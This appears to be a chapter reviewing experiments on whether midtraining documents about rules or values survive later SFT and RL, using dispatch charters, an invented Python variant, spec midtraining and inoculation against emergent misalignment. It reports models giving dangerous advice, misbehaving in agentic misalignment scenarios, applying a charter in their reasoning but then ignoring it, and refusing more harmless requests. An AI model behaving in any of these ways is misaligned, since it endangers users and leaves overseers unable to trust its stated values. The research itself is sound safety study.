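The experiment takes place in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The clerk sees each voyage's difficulty, any special skill it needs, and a list of crews with their records and prices.

Some clerks follow a charter with seven rules. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any special skill the voyage needs. Among qualifying crews, the voyage goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank. These clerks ignore price, while other clerks maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

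Because the charter ignores price, a program can set the prices so that both approaches pick the same crew or different ones. The experiment had four steps:

1. Midtrain one copy of a base model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. The documents make up half of the mix, and the rest is general text.
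2. Train all three on 100 million tokens of ordinary chats from Olmo 3's data.
3. Fine-tune them on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favour the same crew. The responses name the crew and give no reason.
4. Test them on decisions where the charter and profit favour different crews.

The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. Its 190 million training tokens were 47.5 million tokens of documents, shown four times. The table gives the share of test decisions that followed the charter, then the share that maximised profit. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

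| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated text | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When the fine-tuning examples fitted both approaches, the documents determined which one the model followed. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit, the charter model followed its charter only 8 percentage points more often than the control. When 164 examples favoured the charter instead, the control chose the charter's crew 77% of the time, even though it had never seen a document about the charter.

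Baines and colleagues describe the effect as a reversal in both directions, but the profit model still chose profit slightly more often after 164 examples against it. The profit version of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, did switch and chose the charter's crew 78% of the time.

A simple calculation shows why so few examples can matter. Treat the charter and profit as two hypotheses about how clerks decide, with midtraining setting the initial odds. After examples y₁, y₂, …, the odds in favour of the charter are

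odds after = odds before × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | charter) / P(yᵢ | profit).

An example that is equally likely under either approach, charter or profit, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. Suppose a clerk picks the crew its own approach favours 90% of the time and the crew the other approach favours 5% of the time. Each example that favours profit divides the odds for the charter by 18 (90% / 5%), so four of them turn odds of 10,000 to 1 for the charter into about 10 to 1 against it.

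Profit explains all 8,192 examples and the charter only 8,028, so an ideal learner would also have switched. The main result therefore doesn't by itself show that midtraining is weak.

The effect of midtraining held up less well in another test, in which fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air on a mixture of examples removed most of it. In the mixture, 80% of the examples fitted both approaches, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. By the calculation above, the two sets of 10% should have cancelled and left the initial odds unchanged.

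Adding more documents did little to stop later training from overriding them. With a billion tokens of charter documents, the model followed the charter 89% of the time after neutral fine-tuning, but only 17% after fine-tuning with 164 examples that favoured profit. Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters showed the same drop, while midtraining never affected a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

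The 164 profit examples also made the charter model sensitive to price. The charter's crew cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew. The model kept choosing the charter's crew after neutral fine-tuning, even when the researchers raised its price, but after the profit examples it chose that crew much less often as the price difference grew.

The Tarn company could have this problem if it fine-tunes on old support chats. If one chat in fifty tells a customer to open the battery case and the others don't mention opening it, the company's documents about the rule may have little effect on what the model tells customers.

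### Reciting the charter without following it

The company might not notice the problem if it only asked the model about the rule. Baines and colleagues gave two versions of the charter model a multiple-choice quiz on the seven rules and asked them to explain how they would choose a crew. The first version had trained on neutral examples only, and the second on the set with 164 profit examples. They did about equally well, even though the first followed the charter 90% of the time and the second 13%.

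The two versions also expressed similar values. They preferred following rules to making more money about equally often. In one question, for example, a fairness policy entitled one supplier to the next order, but another supplier was cheaper. The two versions were also about equally likely to bring the charter's rules into unrelated situations, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses.

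The fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's decisions without erasing the charter or changing the model's stated values. This resembles the hidden facts in the forgetting experiments, except that here the model could still state the rules when asked but didn't apply them when assigning crews.

The researchers told midtrained versions of Gemma 3 27B to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter, without listing its rules. Neither instruction made a significant difference, but the models followed the charter more often when the prompt listed the rules. For a short rule like the one about the battery case, the Tarn company could put it in the system prompt.

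### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

The first experiment tested midtraining against contradictory examples, but midtraining might also fill gaps in the examples, since a developer can't demonstrate every rule in every situation. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models only on decisions where the charter conflicted with profit and the response followed the charter. Five of the seven rules decided the outcome in these examples. The other two, the weekly limit on voyages and the tie-break on deferrals, never did, although the midtraining documents covered both.

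All the models, including the controls, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents made no difference there. Midtraining on the charter helped with the other two rules, but the models still broke them about half the time or more. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for its control, and Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its control.

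Even this improvement depended partly on demonstrations. About half of the charter documents contained a worked case, such as a memo correcting a wrong assignment. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with general descriptions of those rules, the improvement shrank in both models.

They also removed the worked cases for all seven rules from the documents for Gemma 3 12B, then fine-tuned it on neutral examples. Midtraining raised the share of charter choices from 22% to only 37%, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases. A worked case is close to a fine-tuning example in another format, so some of the apparent learning from descriptions is learning from examples.

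#### An invented programming language

A second experiment used Python 4, an invented version of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons, lists count from 1 instead of 0, and functions can't return values. The researchers midtrained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on solutions that used four of its unusual rules. Four other rules, such as writing AND in capitals, never applied to the code in these solutions.

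The table gives the share of test answers that used each set of rules before fine-tuning, after 256 examples and after 1,024.

| Model | Rules in the examples | Rules missing from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 81% → 83% | 48% → 25% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 91% → 88% | 60% → 59% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 90% → 91% | 75% → 68% → 50% |

Fine-tuning on some of the rules made the models less likely to use the others, possibly because they learned to write ordinary Python with four changes, as in every example. GLM-4.5-Air still used the rules left out of fine-tuning half the time, whereas a control trained without the documents never did.

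The models meanwhile solved more problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules, almost always by finding a workaround, such as multiplying two tables of numbers without the new operator. A developer who counted only correct programs would have concluded that the models had learned the whole language.

### From SFT to RL

Baines and colleagues also replaced SFT with RL in the dispatch experiment. They wanted a model that could already reason, so they midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B and transferred the change to the finished assistant:

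W_new = W_assistant + (W_midtrained − W_base),

where each W is a full set of weights. They then trained the new model on neutral decisions, either by SFT or by rewarding it for choosing the right crew.

In the full results, the charter model followed the charter 40% of the time after SFT, compared with 20% for the control. The main text gives a larger difference of 34 points. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models preferred profit. With written reasoning, the charter model followed the charter moderately more often than the control before RL, but 256 steps of RL slightly reduced this difference.

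In its reasoning, the charter model often used the charter's rules to narrow down the choice, sometimes repeating exact phrases from the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

One possible explanation is that RL strengthens whatever method the model already uses successfully. Before any dispatch training, the charter model chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew. Adding up prices is also easier than applying seven rules in order, and earns the same reward on neutral decisions.

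RL doesn't always override what documents taught. Anthropic's gains from constitution documents lasted through RL that rewarded similar behaviour, while OpenAI found that the expected differences mostly faded during RL on reasoning problems. Whether the documents' effect survives probably depends on both what the RL rewards and how much RL there is.

### A case where midtraining gave more protection

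Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which describes how a developer wants its model to behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec their documents discussed.

Baines and colleagues repeated part of this work on six models. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordable prices or to America, and the fine-tuning examples favoured cream cheese. If T is how strongly a model expresses one of these values, the documents changed what the model learned from fine-tuning when

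T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0.

A high score from the model with both kinds of training isn't enough, because documents about America can make a model more patriotic without any fine-tuning. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six gave a clearly positive result, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect.

They also repeated a more serious test, the agentic misalignment scenarios, after replacing some of the fine-tuning examples with ones that violated the spec. With no such examples, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 6% of runs if it had trained on the spec documents and 44% if it had not. When 2% of the examples violated the spec, it misbehaved in 31% of runs with the documents and 65% without them. Both versions became much worse, but the gap between them only narrowed from 38 to 34 percentage points. When 20% of the examples violated the spec,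 the version with documents misbehaved in 67% of runs, no better than the original assistant.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, was less sensitive, and returned to its original level only when 80% of the examples violated the spec.

Midtraining therefore gave these models more lasting protection than the dispatch models. The other fine-tuning examples may explain the difference. In the dispatch experiment, they were neutral and named only a crew. Here, they supported the spec and included written reasoning, so most of the fine-tuning agreed with the documents.

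### When later training is about something else

Later training can weaken the documents' effect without contradicting them. In April 2026, Brazilek and Tidmarsh reported how much compassion for animals remained after they fine-tuned their two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. Their test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management, and a language model judges whether each answer takes animals' interests seriously.

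| Unrelated instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first 2,500 examples removed most of the advantage, and after 5,000 the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The advantage shrank for a different reason between 2,500 and 5,000 examples. The document version improved slightly, but the other version improved by 10 points and caught up. The test partly measures skill at answering questions, which ordinary instruction data teaches.

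This result conflicts with the lasting effects that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used only about 5 million tokens of animal documents.

Some effects of the documents did last through later training. In another comparison, models trained on documents about animals showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference was still significant after SFT. In a third experiment, SFT on general instructions greatly reduced compassion for animals, but RL for general helpfulness did not. The dispatch experiment found the opposite, with RL reducing the documents' influence more than SFT did. The dispatch RL rewarded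 the model for picking the cheapest crew, whereas the helpfulness RL did not particularly reward neglecting animals.

*Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), by Cho, Tice and colleagues, studied midtraining on documents about a constitution. According to Baines and colleagues, the midtraining helped in several settings, but its effects were weaker after SFT when models had to resist active pressure or deal with conflict.

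### Preparing a model for bad examples

If a developer expects some bad examples in post-training, they could use midtraining documents to teach the model in advance how to interpret them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea, called inoculation midtraining, in September 2026. Their documents describe AIs that misbehave in a quarantine mode, where researchers study unsafe behaviour, but behave well everywhere else. A token the model has never seen before marks this mode, so the model learns the token's meaning entirely from the documents.

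They midtrained the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA with 120 billion parameters, on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. After teaching it to chat, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice. The system prompt in these examples said the model was in quarantine mode. Such training normally makes a model give bad advice and misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

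The researchers then tested the model without the special token. The table shows rates averaged over five versions of the fine-tuning data. For the last three rows, the researchers used ordinary words in the prompt to tell the model that it was in a certain mode.

| Model and test prompt | Dangerous advice | Other misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
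| Documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents cut both kinds of misconduct by more than half. The model also kept harmless features of the fine-tuning data. If the dangerous advice was in German, the model tended to answer other questions in German too, without becoming as misaligned. But the last three rows show that training on dangerous advice also taught the model to misbehave in situations that merely resembled the marked one. Before that training, the prompts in those rows had caused almost no misconduct.

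#### How much the documents' content mattered

The researchers also tried documents about harmless modes, such as one in which the AI relates every question to baking. These documents reduced dangerous advice by 9 points on average and other misconduct by 13, while documents about unsafe behaviour reduced them by about 32 and 20. So the content mattered, especially for dangerous advice, but much of the effect on other misconduct may come from having a separately marked context.

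More text did not always help. Ten million tokens had little effect, and the best result came at 300 million. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rate of dangerous advice rose back to 38%. The researchers suggest that at that volume the model may learn more from the repeated examples of misconduct than from the condition attached to them, as in Mayne and colleagues' work on negation.

#### Inoculation under RL

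When RL rewarded dangerous advice, models without protection became misaligned almost all the time. Models midtrained on a mixture of three kinds of unsafe behaviour stayed close to zero misalignment outside quarantine mode in every run, but models midtrained on only one kind did not. The harmless documents did not protect the model in this case.

The protection was weaker when the reward also depended on following instructions about format, such as avoiding exclamation marks. The models learned to follow such instructions outside quarantine mode, as intended. But they also misbehaved more when a test question contained similar instructions, because training had linked the format to dangerous advice.

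Inoculation prompting, a much simpler method, often did as well as midtraining or better. The developer uses a system prompt to explicitly instruct the model to give harmful advice during the bad training, then removes the prompt afterwards. After SFT, this led to dangerous advice less often than midtraining did, a similar rate of other misconduct, and better transfer of harmless styles. But in the first RL experiment, at least one run with inoculation prompting failed, while the midtraining mixture worked in every run.

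A special token may not need midtraining either. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a method in which the developer trains only the new token's vectors and then uses the token as the entire system prompt during fine-tuning.

### Would a frontier laboratory get better results?

Baines and colleagues used only published methods and expect that leading laboratories have better ones. Their post-training was much lighter than a commercial developer's. The chat training used about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training and no RL on human preferences. Their dispatch responses also included no reasons, although the advice experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that well-reasoned responses teach values much better. In one variation, adding a sentence in which the clerk referred to the charter had little effect, but this is far less than the careful reasoning in Anthropic's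 data.

Some evidence points the other way. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, closely followed the method of Li and colleagues with Gemini 3 Flash and found that chat fine-tuning instilled good traits more dependably than documents did. Access to a frontier model was therefore not enough to make documents reliable.

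Anthropic's published experiments did not add examples that contradicted the constitution, so its success doesn't show whether what the documents taught would survive such examples. What better documents teach might survive them, but nobody outside the laboratories can check this until a laboratory publishes the test.

A more serious limitation is that the settings were invented. This made the dispatch experiment easy to control, because the model knew nothing about the charter beforehand and the researchers could adjust prices until the control chose fairly evenly. But nothing else the model has learned supports a rule about registry ranks. Honesty, by contrast, appears throughout pretraining text and in most post-training data, so 164 dishonest examples might weaken it less. The Qwen results fit this idea, though those models also had better fine-tuning data.

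Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), by some of the same researchers, argues that the field needs more natural test models. In support, it reports that midtraining GLM-4.5-Air left the model's general knowledge largely unchanged but made its preferences less consistent and caused it to refuse more harmless requests.

Most of the dispatch results also come from one training run per condition. Each figure in the main comparison covers 3,000 decisions, so it is precise for that model, but another run could produce a model that behaves differently. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their RL runs and found large differences in when misconduct appeared. The fall from 90% to 13% is too large, and too similar across models, to be due to chance in a single run. The rise from 26% to 37% on undemonstrated rules in Gemma 3 27B is much less certain.
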